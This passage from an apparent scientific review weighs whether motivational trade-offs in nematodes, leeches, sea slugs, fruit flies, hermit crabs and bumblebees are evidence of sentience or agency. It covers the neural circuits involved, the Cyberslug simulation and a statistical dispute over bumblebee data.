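The presumption that the worm feels nothing also needs support, since nobody can observe this directly. The usual reason given is that its nervous system is so simple. That is a reason to discount trade-offs produced by similarly simple mechanisms, but it doesn't settle how to interpret those produced by more complex ones.

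Brown and Birch (2025) reply to this objection in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* They accept that the worm makes simple trade-offs, through a mechanism that is plausibly too simple to support conscious experience. They take this to show that the nature of the trade-off and the neural mechanism behind it matter, and they examine how. In 2021, Birch and other colleagues had already doubted that the worm met their criterion, because one reflex seemed merely to inhibit another. That description fits the tyramine loop fairly well, since the loop strengthens or weakens an avoidance response, although the resulting behaviour is graded and depends on hunger.

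The reply saves the test, but it means that a crossing rate that rises with hunger and falls with danger can no longer count for much by itself, because the worm produces one. Anyone who cites a crab's trade-off as evidence of pain has to show that it differs from the worm's in a relevant way, or investigate the crab's neurons, whose connections nobody has mapped as completely as the worm's. They also need a definition of "simple" that does not depend on which animals they already believe to be sentient, or they would be excluding the worm only because it is inconvenient.

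Another option is to keep the test and accept that worms are sentient. Zalucki and colleagues apply eight criteria for sentience that Crump and colleagues proposed in 2022, and find that the worm meets five:

- It has nociceptors.
- Parts of its brain combine information from different senses.
- Chemicals that affect the nervous system change its response to harmful stimuli.
- It makes motivational trade-offs.
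- It learns by association.

Crump and colleagues judged some crabs and lobsters highly likely to be sentient because they met at least three criteria. By that standard, the worm would still qualify without its trade-offs. Barron and Klein excluded worms in 2016, arguing that they lack an integrated model of space. Zalucki and colleagues point out that later experiments showed worms can learn to navigate a T-shaped maze to find food, and can still do so after experimenters remove the food cues. Someone who accepts sentience in worms is therefore being consistent. But Irvine disputes several of the criteria, so counting how many the worm meets does not answer her objection.

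Zalucki and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the worm is sentient, though they do not believe its trade-offs show this, and ask which neurons would have to produce the experience. For the octanol trade-off, they identify two pairs of sensory neurons, ASH and AWC, and three pairs of interneurons, AIB, RIM and AVA. Destroying ASH makes worms unresponsive to dilute octanol, and destroying AIB makes hungry worms stop as quickly as fed ones. They conclude that this circuit is necessary and sufficient for the trade-off.

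Zalucki and colleagues then compare the worm's circuit with the human spinal cord, the retina and the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. All three have similar layers of connected neurons, and none is necessary or sufficient for experience. Electrically stimulating the optic nerve, for example, produces visual sensations without any signal from the retina. If circuits like these do not produce experience in humans, the researchers see little reason to think a similar one does in a worm. They therefore reject trade-offs as sufficient evidence of sentience.

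This is stronger support than a neuron count for the presumption that worms feel nothing, but it has gaps. Zalucki and colleagues acknowledge that no study has selectively silenced or activated RIM or AVA and measured the response to octanol, so they infer the role of these neurons partly from other tasks. The anatomical comparison is also loose, because layered circuits with feedback are common in nervous systems and probably occur in the parts of the human brain that do support experience. Feedback connections also outnumber forward ones in the human visual pathway, whereas forward ones dominate in the worm.

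Zalucki and colleagues also ask what is left for experience to explain once a circuit explains the behaviour, and they ask the same about hunger in mice. But neuroscientists may one day explain human trade-offs just as completely, and people would still feel pain. A full account of the worm's circuit would therefore not show that the worm feels nothing.

### What the worm shows about agency

Irvine's objection does not apply directly to agency. It depends on the creature clearly lacking the property in question, and someone who is confident that a worm feels nothing need not be confident that it lacks agency. Biologists readily describe the worm's behaviour in terms of goals. Haley and Chalasani (2024), for example, call its foraging "goal-oriented" in *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis*.

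The worm meets Militello's criteria for an agent more clearly than a neutrophil does, because hunger and drying out threaten the worm itself rather than a larger body that it serves. But the worm would meet these criteria just as well if it fled from every barrier, so the trade-off adds little to the case for its agency.

An action is goal-directed in the strict laboratory sense only if it depends on knowing what it will lead to and on how much that outcome is currently worth. Hungry worms cross the copper barrier more often, which seems to fit the second condition, since hunger makes food more valuable. But hunger works largely by weakening the worms' response to copper, and hungry worms cross more readily even when no food odour comes from the other side, so they may not be accepting the copper in return for food they expect. Worms were also more likely to turn round and cross back when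 diacetyl, the food odour, was absent, but a worm that simply follows an odour would also stay on the far side when the odour is there.

A stricter test would separate the odour from what the worm has learned about the food. Experimenters could train worms to associate an odour with a particular food, make that food harmful to them elsewhere, and then offer the odour alone across a barrier. If the worms crossed less often than before, and less often than worms for which the food was still good, they would be using what they knew about the outcome. If they crossed just as often, they might still count as agents on a less demanding theory, but not because they were willing to cross.

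## Leeches, sea slugs and flies: how one behaviour silences another

Hunger lets a nematode cross a harmful barrier mainly by weakening its response to the barrier. One behaviour can suppress another at many points between the sense organs and the muscles. Where this happens determines how much of the danger the nervous system still registers when the animal acts. Experiments on leeches, sea slugs and fruit flies show suppression at three different points.

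### A leech that ignores a prod

The European medicinal leech may go a year between meals, and when it finds blood it takes in more than eight times its weight. Gaudry and Kristan (2012), in *Decision Points*, review how feeding affects the leech's other behaviour. A leech that is not feeding pulls back its head when something touches its front end, bends when touched in the middle, and swims or crawls away when touched at the rear. During a meal these responses largely disappear, and prodding the leech changes neither how long it feeds nor how much it takes in. *The Role of the Gustatory System in the Coordination of Feeding* reports that leeches feed even after experimenters remove the body wall and internal organs.

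Touch excites pressure-sensitive neurons called P cells, which pass the signal on to other neurons. In 2009, Gaudry and Kristan recorded from them in a partly dissected leech. As *A classic model animal in the 21st century* describes, the front half could feed normally while the back half was exposed for electrodes. Feeding reduced the responses that P cells evoked in their target neurons, some by more than half.

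This could mean that the targets had become less sensitive or that the P cells were releasing less transmitter. To tell which, Gaudry and Kristan made a P cell fire twice, half a second apart. If the targets had become less sensitive, both responses would have shrunk in the same proportion. If the P cell was releasing less transmitter the first time, it would have more left for the second, so the second response would shrink less. The second response did shrink less, which indicates that feeding acts on the P cells' terminals, where they release transmitter. Serotonin had the same effect when Gaudry and Kristan applied it, and a drug that blocks serotonin reversed it, though they do not know which neurons release the serotonin during a meal.

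Feeding keeps touch from triggering swimming, but the rest of the swimming circuit still works. When Gaudry and Kristan injected current into cell 204, a neuron that can start swimming and lies two synapses beyond the P cells, the back half of the leech swam while the front half went on feeding.

This is clear suppression, but it does not establish a motivational trade-off. In a trade-off, the leech would abandon its meal at some level of harm, and that level would rise with the value of the meal. The P cells still transmit part of their signal, so a severe enough injury might stop the meal, but the review gives no such level. Hunger affects whether a leech starts to feed, since hungry leeches bite warm objects that full ones ignore. Food quality also matters. During a meal, a leech ignores quinine, a bitter substance, on its lip but stops feeding when quinine reaches its gut. Neither finding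 shows that a leech will tolerate more harm for a better meal.

Natural selection may have given blood-feeding leeches a fixed priority for feeding, so that the individual animal makes no comparison at the time. Gaudry and Kristan describe tests on three blood-feeding species and three carnivorous ones. All six responded to touch in much the same way before feeding. During feeding, the blood-feeders responded far less, while the carnivores responded as before. Blood-feeding probably evolved several times among leeches, so diet explains the difference better than ancestry does. An animal that may not eat again for a year loses a great deal by letting go, so an inherited priority for feeding would serve it well.

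Other animals have different priorities and resolve conflicts between them in different parts of the nervous system. In the pond snail, touching the lips interrupts feeding. *Interneuronal Mechanism for Tinbergen's Hierarchical Model of Behavioral Choice* traces this to an interneuron that activates withdrawal and inhibits feeding. Some conflicts may be resolved before they reach the central nervous system. Fruit flies avoid carbon dioxide, but ripe fruit gives it off. Gaudry and Kristan cite recordings in which other odours from the fruit directly inhibited the fly's carbon dioxide receptors.

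### A sea slug that turns towards what it would otherwise avoid

*Pleurobranchaea californica* is a blind sea slug that preys on other sea slugs, including its own species. Gillette, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Cost-benefit analysis potential in feeding behavior of a predatory snail*, measured how concentrated a food stimulus had to be before a slug extended its proboscis and bit. This feeding threshold rose as slugs became fuller. Food stimuli also tended to make slugs withdraw or turn away, but the threshold for avoidance was low and stayed about the same as they filled up. A full slug can therefore turn away from a concentration of food that a hungry slug would attack.

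In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Attack or retreat?*, Gillette explains that when a slug turns away from food, the smell may come from an animal that could eat the slug, and that a slug that does not respond at all has in effect valued the food at less than the effort of attacking. On this reading the behaviour is a trade-off, because the slug risks an encounter only if the food signal is strong enough given how hungry it is.

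Gillette and colleagues also found that noxious chemicals, which usually made slugs turn away, often set off feeding in slugs with low feeding thresholds. This is weak evidence of a trade-off if the chemical comes without food, because the slug is then not accepting harm in return for food it has detected. It may be so ready to feed that it treats almost any stimulus as prey. A conference abstract, *Hunger state modulates the decision of a nudibranch to pursue or evade*, describes a clearer case in another sea slug, *Berghia*, whose stinging prey is the source of both the food and the harm. Starved animals were more likely than sated ones to engage with the prey after touching its tentacles, and less likely to retreat after contact with its stinging threads.

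To find the mechanism, Hirayama and Gillette (2011) studied the slug's nervous system outside its body in *A Neuronal Network Switch for Approach-Avoidance Toggled by Appetitive State*. Hirayama, Catanho and colleagues (2012) summarise the findings in *A Core Circuit Module for Cost/Benefit Decision*. The isolated nervous system still reflected the hunger of the animal it came from. Across 25 preparations, the nerves that drive feeding fired more bursts if the donor had been readier to feed, and the donor's biting threshold accounted for 59% of the variation in a logarithmic plot. The fit looks somewhat better than it is, because the plot leaves out three nervous systems that fired no bursts, all from less hungry slugs.

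The experimenters then stimulated a sensory nerve on one side and recorded the motor signals that would have turned the body. Nervous systems from hungry slugs produced signals for a turn towards the stimulated side, and those from less hungry slugs produced signals for a turn away from it. Driving a single neuron that commands feeding changed an avoidance turn into an approach, and silencing the neuron changed it back. Avoidance therefore seems to be the default, which activity in the feeding network reverses. Hirayama and colleagues propose that a pair of switch neurons, still hypothetical, redirects the sensory signal to the other side of the turning circuit.

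Serotonin has a similar effect to hunger. In *Neuromodulatory Control of a Goal-Directed Decision*, Hirayama, Moroz and colleagues (2014) applied taurine, a mildly noxious substance, to one side of the head in 20 slugs with high feeding thresholds, then injected the slugs with serotonin and repeated the test 12 minutes later.

| Response to taurine | Before serotonin | After serotonin |
|---|---|---|
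| Turned away | 18 | 3 |
| Did not turn | 0 | 11 |
| Turned towards it | 2 | 6 |

Most of the slugs stopped avoiding the taurine but did not approach it. In isolated nervous systems, however, serotonin turned avoidance into approach in all four that the experimenters tested. The experimenters also fed slugs until they would eat no more, which raised the average biting threshold a hundredfold, and then injected four of them with a substance that the body converts into serotonin. The thresholds of these four fell back to their pre-meal level, although their stomachs were still visibly full of squid. The slugs' readiness to feed thus depended on the state of the nervous system, which normally follows the need for food but can change independently of it.

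A feeding leech reduces the touch signal as it enters the nervous system. In the sea slug, the signal still reaches the turning circuit, which uses where the slug was touched to aim the turn, whether the slug attacks or retreats. The slug also has more rigid priorities. According to *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance*, neurons in its feeding circuit suppress withdrawal from touch, while a pair of neurons needed for escape swimming inhibits feeding. One animal can therefore rank some behaviours in a fixed order and adjust the balance between others.

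### The slug's circuit as a program

In *Implementing Goal-Directed Foraging Decisions of a Simpler Nervous System in Simulation*, Brown, Caetano-Anollés and colleagues (2018) turned the circuit into a program called Cyberslug, in which a simulated slug searches for two kinds of prey. "Hermi" is good to eat, while "Flab" represents a species with a stinging defence. Both give off betaine, a chemical that indicates food, and each has its own odour. *Selective prey avoidance learning* reports that real slugs bite the stinging species, quickly reject it and learn to avoid it.

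At each time step, the program updates four main quantities:

1. Nutrition falls by 0.05%, and each prey eaten adds 0.3. Without food, it would halve in about 1,390 steps.
2. Satiation, S, follows nutrition along an S-shaped curve from nearly 0 to 1.
3. Incentive, I, is the attraction of betaine and of Hermi's odour minus the aversion to Flab's odour. What the slug has learned determines how much the two prey odours count.
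4. Appetitive state, A, combines incentive and satiation. If it exceeds 0.245, the slug turns towards the odour, and otherwise it turns away.

Leaving out a term that favours continued avoidance while the slug is turning away, the formula for appetitive state is

A = 0.01 + 1 / (1 + e^(bS − aI))

where a and b are positive constants. Learning follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard formula for learning by association, in which the value V of a prey's odour changes after each encounter by

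ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

Here λ is the maximum value of V, set at 1, and α and β determine the speed of learning. With α at 0.5, as in the program, and β at its maximum of 1, V rises from 0 to 0.5 after one encounter, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. Each encounter halves the gap between what the slug expects and what happens.

The exponential makes the decision look more complicated than it is. Solving for A > 0.245 shows that the slug approaches whenever

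aI > bS − 1.18

This is a simple comparison, like the rule wF − D > 0 for the crayfish, except that satiation raises the incentive the slug requires, whereas hunger multiplied the crayfish's food signal. When satiation is close to 0, the required incentive is negative, so a starving slug approaches even an odour with a negative incentive, such as that of a Flab it has learned to avoid.

Brown and colleagues ran the program with learning and satiation switched on or off, in an arena with ten Flabs and three Hermis. The program replaced each prey when the slug ate it. The figures are averages over six runs of 150,000 steps.

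| Learning | Satiation | Prey eaten | Share that were Hermis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 701 | 21.2% |
| On | Off | 708 | 21.2% |
| Off | On | 119 | 24.1% |
| On | On | 92 | 82.5% |

Hermis made up 23.1% of the prey, so the slug was selective only when it could both learn and become full. Learning alone made no difference, presumably because a slug that never becomes full behaves as if it were always starving. With both mechanisms on, the slug still ate 53 prey when there were only Flabs, compared with 144 when there were only Hermis. Brown and colleagues attribute the Flabs eaten to periods of extreme hunger.

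The match with real slugs is a modest test of the model, because Brown and colleagues built it from what they knew of the animal's behaviour and adjusted the constants over many trials. They also left out pain, so a Flab's sting affects only what the simulated slug learns. The simulation does show that a few lines of arithmetic can produce this kind of trade-off, making the slug take harmful prey when it is starving and refuse good prey when it is full.

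### A male fly that stops noticing the shadow

Cazalé-Debat, Scheunemann and colleagues (2024), in *Mating proximity blinds threat perception*, tested how male fruit flies respond to a threat while courting. They put each male with a decapitated female, so that her behaviour could not affect his. After he had courted steadily for 7 seconds, 2 minutes or 4 minutes, they moved a paddle repeatedly through the overhead light for 30 seconds, which cast a moving shadow like a predator's. They tested about 50 males at each duration and measured how much of the 30 seconds each spent courting and how much he spent fleeing or freezing.

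Males early in courtship stopped at once and defended themselves. The longer they had been courting, the less the shadow affected them, and males that were already copulating ignored it completely. The experimenters traced the change through the following steps:

1. Visual neurons called LC16 respond to the shadow. Males courted through the threat when the experimenters silenced these neurons, and stopped courting without any threat when they activated them.
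2. LC16 excites neurons that release serotonin, which inhibits two groups of neurons that promote courtship.
3. As courtship advances, the male bends his abdomen more often in attempts to mate. Feedback from the bending gradually raises the activity of about seven dopamine neurons on each side of the brain.
4. The dopamine acts on the terminals of LC16 and reduces their response to the shadow.

Two interventions support the later steps. When the experimenters held the male's abdomen still, dopamine activity no longer rose, and LC16 responded to the shadow even late in courtship. When they reduced the number of dopamine receptors in LC16, males broke off courtship to defend themselves even at a late stage. Some of the wiring is less certain, because the experimenters inferred it from a map of a female's brain, and the sexes differ in these circuits.

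Cazalé-Debat and colleagues describe the dopamine as tracking how close the male is to his goal. More precisely, it tracks how much he has bent his abdomen. Artificially induced bending raised dopamine activity even when no female was present. Bending usually comes shortly before mating, so it is a useful proxy for closeness to mating, and a male that relies on it need not represent mating itself.

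The experiment shows that males tolerate more danger as mating approaches, which is close to the definition of a motivational trade-off. It does not show how much danger they would accept, because the shadow was the same at every stage. Mating also does not suppress the response to every threat. Cazalé-Debat and colleagues cite earlier work in which heat shock ended copulation after sperm transfer, a stage at which males still ignored the shadow.

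The suppression resembles the leech's because in both animals a transmitter acts on the terminals of neurons that carry the danger signal. In the leech, that transmitter is serotonin. But serotonin carries the threat's effect on courtship in the fly and promotes approach in the slug, so we cannot tell which inclination it promotes just from finding it in a circuit.

### Does finding the circuit abolish the decision?

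Björn Brembs, a neurogeneticist at the University of Regensburg, uses the fly and the nematode to criticise Jonathan Birch's use of trade-offs as a criterion for sentience. Birch's criteria include the nematode's apparent weighing of hunger against the risk of drying out. Brembs argues that once biologists know the circuit, this weighing reduces to a single inhibitory synapse. An "elemental" account, which describes the parts, thereby discredits the "molar" account, which describes the behaviour as a whole. He also argues that a male fly that keeps courting despite danger has not weighed the danger against mating, because dopamine has changed the value he gives them. As neurobiologists explain more behaviour in this way, any criterion that depends on how we classify behaviour may be left with nothing that meets it, even though the behaviour itself has not changed.

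The worm's tyramine loop is more complex than a single synapse, but listing more of its parts would not answer Brembs, who could make the same point about a circuit with a hundred synapses.

Brembs's contrast between a changed valuation and a weighed decision is more doubtful. Weighing requires values, and a change in one of them can change the outcome while the animal still weighs them. The crayfish in the worked example still compared food with danger, whichever signal had changed. The contrast would hold if the change left the animal with nothing to compare.

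The fly experiments give some support to each side. When Cazalé-Debat and colleagues artificially activated the dopamine neurons, courting males ignored the shadow but solitary males still responded to it. They infer that the dopamine weakens the threat signal without silencing it, leaving enough to make a lone male flee but not enough to outcompete the drive to court. If so, both inclinations still affect the outcome. But in males late in courtship, they recorded no response to the shadow in LC16. If none of the threat signal gets past these neurons, the male has nothing to weigh at that moment, and the researchers' term "love blind" describes him better than "willing to take the risk".

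A more general reply to Brembs is that every decision has some mechanism. Gaudry and Kristan point out that mammals also block pain signals at the terminals of sensory neurons in the spinal cord, using serotonin, noradrenaline and the body's own opioids. Mice become less sensitive to pain when a cat is present. *A common modular design of nervous systems originating in soft-bodied invertebrates* finds functional similarities between the slug's decision circuits and the striatum and hypothalamus, vertebrate brain regions involved in selecting actions and regulating bodily needs. If explaining a choice by its circuit showed that nobody had made a choice, advances in neuroscience would eventually show that humans don't make decisions either. Few people would accept that, and there is no reason to apply the argument only to flies and worms.

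This reply shows that a behaviour with a mechanism can still be a decision. It does not follow that every mechanism that balances two signals is a decision, let alone a conscious one, so a defender of the criterion still has to say which mechanisms count and why. Otherwise Brembs's worry about definitions is justified, because a trade-off would count as evidence only until somebody traced the circuit behind it.

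One possible standard is that both inclinations must still influence the outcome when the animal chooses. The slug seems to meet it, as does the fly early in courtship, but the feeding leech may not. Cyberslug also meets it, because incentive and satiation both enter its sum at every step, and many learning programs would too. Brown and colleagues partly accept this consequence, holding that Cyberslug contains essential elements of a primitive, moment-to-moment consciousness, although they allow that truly sentient virtual entities may not yet exist. Their argument relies heavily on describing the program's variables in terms of motivation and feeling, yet the simulated slug would make the same turns if "appetitive state" were called x. Anyone who wants to count the real slug but not the simulated one needs a difference other than how they combine hunger, food and danger.

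## Hermit crabs and bumblebees: trade-offs offered as evidence of pain

Researchers who think that hermit crabs and bumblebees may feel pain cite both how these animals balance harm against reward and what they do when the harm is not present. A hermit crab can behave differently a day after a shock, and a bumblebee uses learned colours to choose between sugar and heat before it can taste the sugar.

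### Shocks inside the shell

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one without another to move into. The species *Pagurus bernhardus* prefers the shells of flat periwinkles to those of grey top shells. Robert Elwood, a biologist at Queen's University Belfast, and his colleagues used this preference to find out how much shock a crab will bear to keep its shell. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews the experiments. In one of them, Appel and Elwood gave crabs a shock every two seconds and raised the voltage each time. Crabs in the less preferred shells left at 14.99 volts on average, and those in the preferred shells left at 17.7 volts.

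In *Pain experience in hermit crabs?* (2009), Elwood and Appel gave crabs ten 8-volt shocks, 20 seconds apart. Most crabs stayed in their shells, but fewer left preferred shells than less preferred ones. No unshocked crab left its shell. Some of the crabs that left attacked the shell, as they would in a fight over it.

Magee and Elwood (2016), in *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*, varied the risk of leaving the shell instead. They raised the shock by 1 volt every ten seconds until the crab left its shell or the shock reached 25 volts. 95% of the crabs left when the water had no odour, 80% when it had the odour of a harmless animal, and only 41% when it had a predator's odour. However, a high concentration of the harmless odour also kept crabs in their shells, so part of the effect may come from strong smells in general.

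The crabs that left did so at about the same voltage whatever the odour. Brown and Birch write that crabs need a higher voltage to leave when they smell a predator, but Magee and Elwood did not find this. However, averaging only the crabs that left could hide part of such a rise. Suppose five crabs would leave at 10, 14, 18, 22 and 24 volts, an average of 17.6, and the odour adds 6 volts to each threshold. Two would now need more than 25 volts and would never leave, and the other three would average 20 volts, an increase of only 2.4. Alternatively, the odour may stop some crabs from leaving and have no effect on the rest, which would be closer to a switch than to a trade-off. The experiments with two kinds of shell are better evidence of a trade-off, because the voltage at which crabs left changed with shell quality.

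### After the shock has ended

A hermit crab's escape from its shell could be a reflex even if it depends on what the crab stands to lose by leaving, though Elwood argues otherwise. A crayfish's escape neuron becomes harder to fire when the brain inhibits it, and hunger weakens a nematode's response to fructose. A good shell or the smell of a predator could raise the threshold of a crab's escape response in the same way, but nobody has traced the neurons that would show whether this happens.

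The after-effects of a shock are harder to explain this way. Twenty seconds after the last shock, Elwood and Appel offered a new shell to the crabs that had stayed put. The shocked crabs approached it sooner than unshocked ones, probed it less with their claws and were more likely to move in. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes a further experiment in which crabs were offered the new shell between five minutes and 24 hours after the shocks. Elwood reports similar changes in behaviour even after 24 hours, long after a reflex would have ended. The crabs had not learned that changing shells brings relief, either, because they had had no chance to change shells after a shock.

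Shore crabs, which hide under rocks, also remember where they were shocked. In one experiment they could choose between two dark shelters, and in one of them they received a 10-volt shock every five seconds. After the first shocks they tended to return to the same shelter, but by the third trial shocked crabs were more likely than unshocked crabs to switch. When a barrier let them reach only one shelter at a time, they failed to tell the two apart and became less willing to enter either.

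Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, tested whether shore crabs weigh the memory of a shock against the present discomfort of bright light. Crabs that had received a 12-volt shock in a shelter became less likely to enter it in later trials, but more of them entered when the light outside was bright. Shocked crabs also hesitated longer before entering. Barr and Elwood caution that the shock, which they aimed at the fifth pair of legs, may simply have made walking harder.

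These results rule out a simple reflex, but a state can outlast its cause without being a feeling. Crayfish choose dark places more often after shocks. This effect almost disappears within an hour, and drugs that relieve anxiety in humans reduce it. The crayfish may feel anxious, or a chemical change may make them seek the dark without feeling anything, much as an injection of serotonin makes a sea slug readier to feed. Briffa (2022), in *When should we ascribe sentience to animals?*, accepts that the hermit crab results are compatible with sentience but prefers simpler explanations until experiments can tell them apart. Elwood agrees that the results don't prove pain, but he argues that each consistent result adds to the possibility, and that this possibility is enough to justify treating the animals with care.

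### Hot feeders and learned colours

*Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which bees had to rely on what they had learned. The researchers let one bee at a time into an arena with four feeders. Two feeders of one colour, pink or yellow, held a 40% sucrose solution. The two of the other colour held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. Each bee made five to ten trips from the nest. After a 45-minute break, the researchers heated the two feeders that always held 40% to 55 °C, left the others at room temperature, and let the bee forage again.

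Before the heating, bees preferred the 40% feeders whenever the alternative was weaker. When all four feeders held 40%, the bees divided their visits evenly, and heating two of the feeders cut those two's share of visits from 50% to 30%. Brown and Birch overstate this result when they describe the bees as overwhelmingly choosing the unheated feeders. The weaker the alternative, the more the bees fed at the hot feeders.

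Gibbons and colleagues based their conclusion on a more specific finding. Bees visited the 40% feeders less as the alternative improved, and this decline was steeper when the 40% feeders were hot. So heat put the bees off more when they could get nearly the same sugar elsewhere. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. They reported a P value of 0.039 for it, so if there were no interaction, chance alone would produce one at least this strong in about 4% of such experiments.

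### Why the interaction matters

Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda of Newcastle University disputed this result in *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees* (2026). They used signal detection theory, which treats a choice as a comparison between a noisy internal signal and a fixed boundary. They had already modelled bees this way with Procenko in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward* (2024), where the noise explains why a bee can choose differently in the same situation.

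An invented example shows why a trade-off in the ordinary sense did not satisfy them. Suppose that the log-odds of choosing the 40% feeder, which are the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of not choosing it, are

0.1d − 2h

where d is the difference in sugar between the feeders in percentage points, and h is 1 if the 40% feeder is hot and 0 if it is not. The last column of the table adds an interaction, 0.05dh, to the formula.

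| Sugar difference | Choice of 40% feeder, unheated | Heated, without interaction | Heated, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | 50% | 73% |
| 30 | 95% | 73% | 92% |

In the third column, heat subtracts 2 from the log-odds in every row, which cancels the effect of 20 points of sugar. The choice of the hot feeder still rises from 12% to 73% as the sugar difference grows, so this rise doesn't show that a better reward weakens the bee's aversion to heat. Heat seems to matter less at a difference of 30, where choice falls only from 95% to 73%, because percentages bunch together as they approach 100. In the last column, the effect of heat on the log-odds does shrink, from 2 at a difference of zero to 0.5 at a difference of 30. Gibbons and colleagues report a negative interaction because they measured the sugar in the alternative feeder,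 which goes up as the difference goes down.

The third column meets this report's definition of a motivational trade-off, but so does a bacterium that sums two signals. Read and Nityananda therefore ask for more before they count a trade-off as evidence of sentience. In their 2026 reply, *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues attribute two requirements to them. The animal must rely on internal representations rather than direct sensation, and the two stimuli must interact statistically. Read and Nityananda grant that the bees meet the first, because the bees chose by colour without sensing the sucrose. Both sides accept the second as a fair test but disagree about whether the data pass it.

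The interaction test proves less than either side suggests. An interaction shows that the two signals' effects don't simply add up, but a simple mechanism could still produce it, since one signal can weaken the response to another in a nematode and even in a single neutrophil. The absence of an interaction doesn't rule out conscious comparison either, because a person who consciously compared every pleasure and pain at fixed rates would show none.

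Careless choices can also make an interaction appear in the data when the underlying rule has none. Suppose a bee follows the formula without interaction but picks a feeder at random on one visit in ten. The measured effect of heat on the log-odds would then be 1.68 at a sugar difference of zero and 1.40 at a difference of 30, so heat would appear to matter less when the reward is better.

### The dispute over the bees' data

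Gibbons and colleagues tested 41 bees but excluded nine from the main analysis because they had shown no significant preference for the sweeter feeder before the heating. Read and Nityananda objected that this removed "nearly a third" of the bees. Gibbons and colleagues replied that nine out of 41 is about 22%. However, ten of the 41 bees had equal sugar in all four feeders, and none of these was excluded. The other groups lost nine out of 31, or 29%, which may be the figure the critics had in mind.

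The exclusion is reasonable because a bee that has not learned which feeder is sweeter cannot trade sweetness against heat. But the rule was stricter for bees with unequal feeders. They had to show a significant preference to be included, while bees with equal feeders only had to show no significant preference. A bee that made few visits would therefore tend to be excluded if its feeders were unequal and included if they were equal.

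Most of the argument concerns how the statistical model should treat differences between bees. Each bee made many visits, and visits by the same bee resemble one another. Read and Nityananda proposed a model in which each bee has its own baseline preference but heat affects all bees equally. Gibbons and colleagues let the effect of heat differ from bee to bee as well. The table, which draws on their reply, compares the two models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra complexity. Lower scores are better, but only scores for the same set of bees are comparable.

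| Bees analysed | Effect of heat | Interaction | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Differs between bees | Negative, P = 0.033 | 230.29 |
| 32 | Same for all bees | Positive and significant, but not without bee 40 | 313.52 |
| 41 | Differs between bees | Negative, P = 0.037 | 386.95 |
| 41 | Same for all bees | Not significant | 473.6 |

The critics had also examined a third model, which allowed for differences between colonies as well as between bees. In that model, the negative interaction disappeared when they removed bee 40. They thought the published result came from this model because the paper's main text mistakenly reported its output, P = 0.039. Gibbons and colleagues had settled on a simpler model, described in the supporting information, which gives P = 0.033. They have since corrected the figure. In the simpler model, the interaction remains when bee 40 is removed (P = 0.041).

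Read and Nityananda simplified the model because the software gave a "singularity" warning, which means that the data are not enough to estimate every quantity in the model. Gibbons and colleagues attribute the warning to the baseline preferences, which differed so little between bees once the model had accounted for sugar that it could not separate those differences from the responses to heat. When they dropped the baseline differences and kept the differences in response to heat, the warning went away and the interaction remained.

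On this point Gibbons and colleagues have the better argument. If bees differ in how they respond to heat, a model that leaves out those differences will count repeated visits by one unusual bee as independent evidence. That would explain why the result of the critics' model could depend on a single bee. The bees did differ greatly. The variance of 7.02 in their responses corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6 on the log-odds scale, which is larger than the effect of heat in the invented example.

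The same variation is a reason for caution about the result. Each bee encountered only one sugar difference, so the experiment never showed an individual bee accepting more heat for more sugar. The interaction comes from comparing ten bees that had equal feeders with 22 bees spread over three other groups. When individuals vary this much, a few unusual bees in one group could produce or hide the interaction. All three P values from the better model are also between 0.03 and 0.05.

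After the reply, the critics maintained their conclusion in *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception in bees* (Read and Nityananda, 2026), again using the original data. Further analysis of the same 41 bees is unlikely to end the disagreement, but a new experiment could if it tested each bee at several sugar differences and set the rule for excluding bees in advance.

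### What the bees remember

The evidence that bees used memory does not depend on the interaction. Bees cannot detect unscented sucrose without tasting it. On average, they landed on a feeder without feeding 2.45 times on their first trip and 1.09 times on their last, so they had evidently learned to tell the feeders apart by colour or position.

*Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate experiment that tested bees without sugar or heat. The bees first learned about two feeders. One held 40% sucrose and was cool at first, then hot. The other held 10% sucrose for one group of bees and 40% for another. In the test, the feeders kept their colours and positions but held only water at room temperature. Bees that had been offered 40% sucrose in both feeders still avoided the one that had been hot, while bees that had been offered 10% in the alternative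 still preferred it.

Brown and Birch point out that this test involved only ten bees. Gibbons and colleagues found no significant difference between the bees' choices in the test and their earlier choices with sugar and heat, but with so few bees they could have detected only a very large difference. The result is promising but needs a larger sample.

Memory separates the bee from the nematode, whose response depends on the chemicals it meets at the time, and brings the bee closer to goal-directed action in the strict sense. But a bee could pass the memory test without remembering sugar or heat as such. Suppose it stores a single value for each colour, which it raises for sweetness and lowers for heat after each visit, as Cyberslug adjusts the value of a prey's odour. If the value were 3 for yellow and 1 for pink by the time of the test, the bee would fly to yellow. Sugar and heat would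 already have been combined during training, so there would be no conflict between them when the bee chose.

Experimenters could find out by teaching bees about the two outcomes separately. Colour would signal how much sugar a feeder held, and pattern would signal whether it was hot. They would then test the bees on new combinations of colour and pattern, without sugar or heat. If the bees accepted the heat pattern only with the high-sugar colour, they would be combining two memories when they chose. A single stored value for each feeder could not explain this, because the bees would never have visited a feeder with that combination. However, they might simply be adding a learned value for the colour to another for the pattern, which would be a trade-off from memory but would not show that they pictured either outcome.

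### From a trade-off to pain

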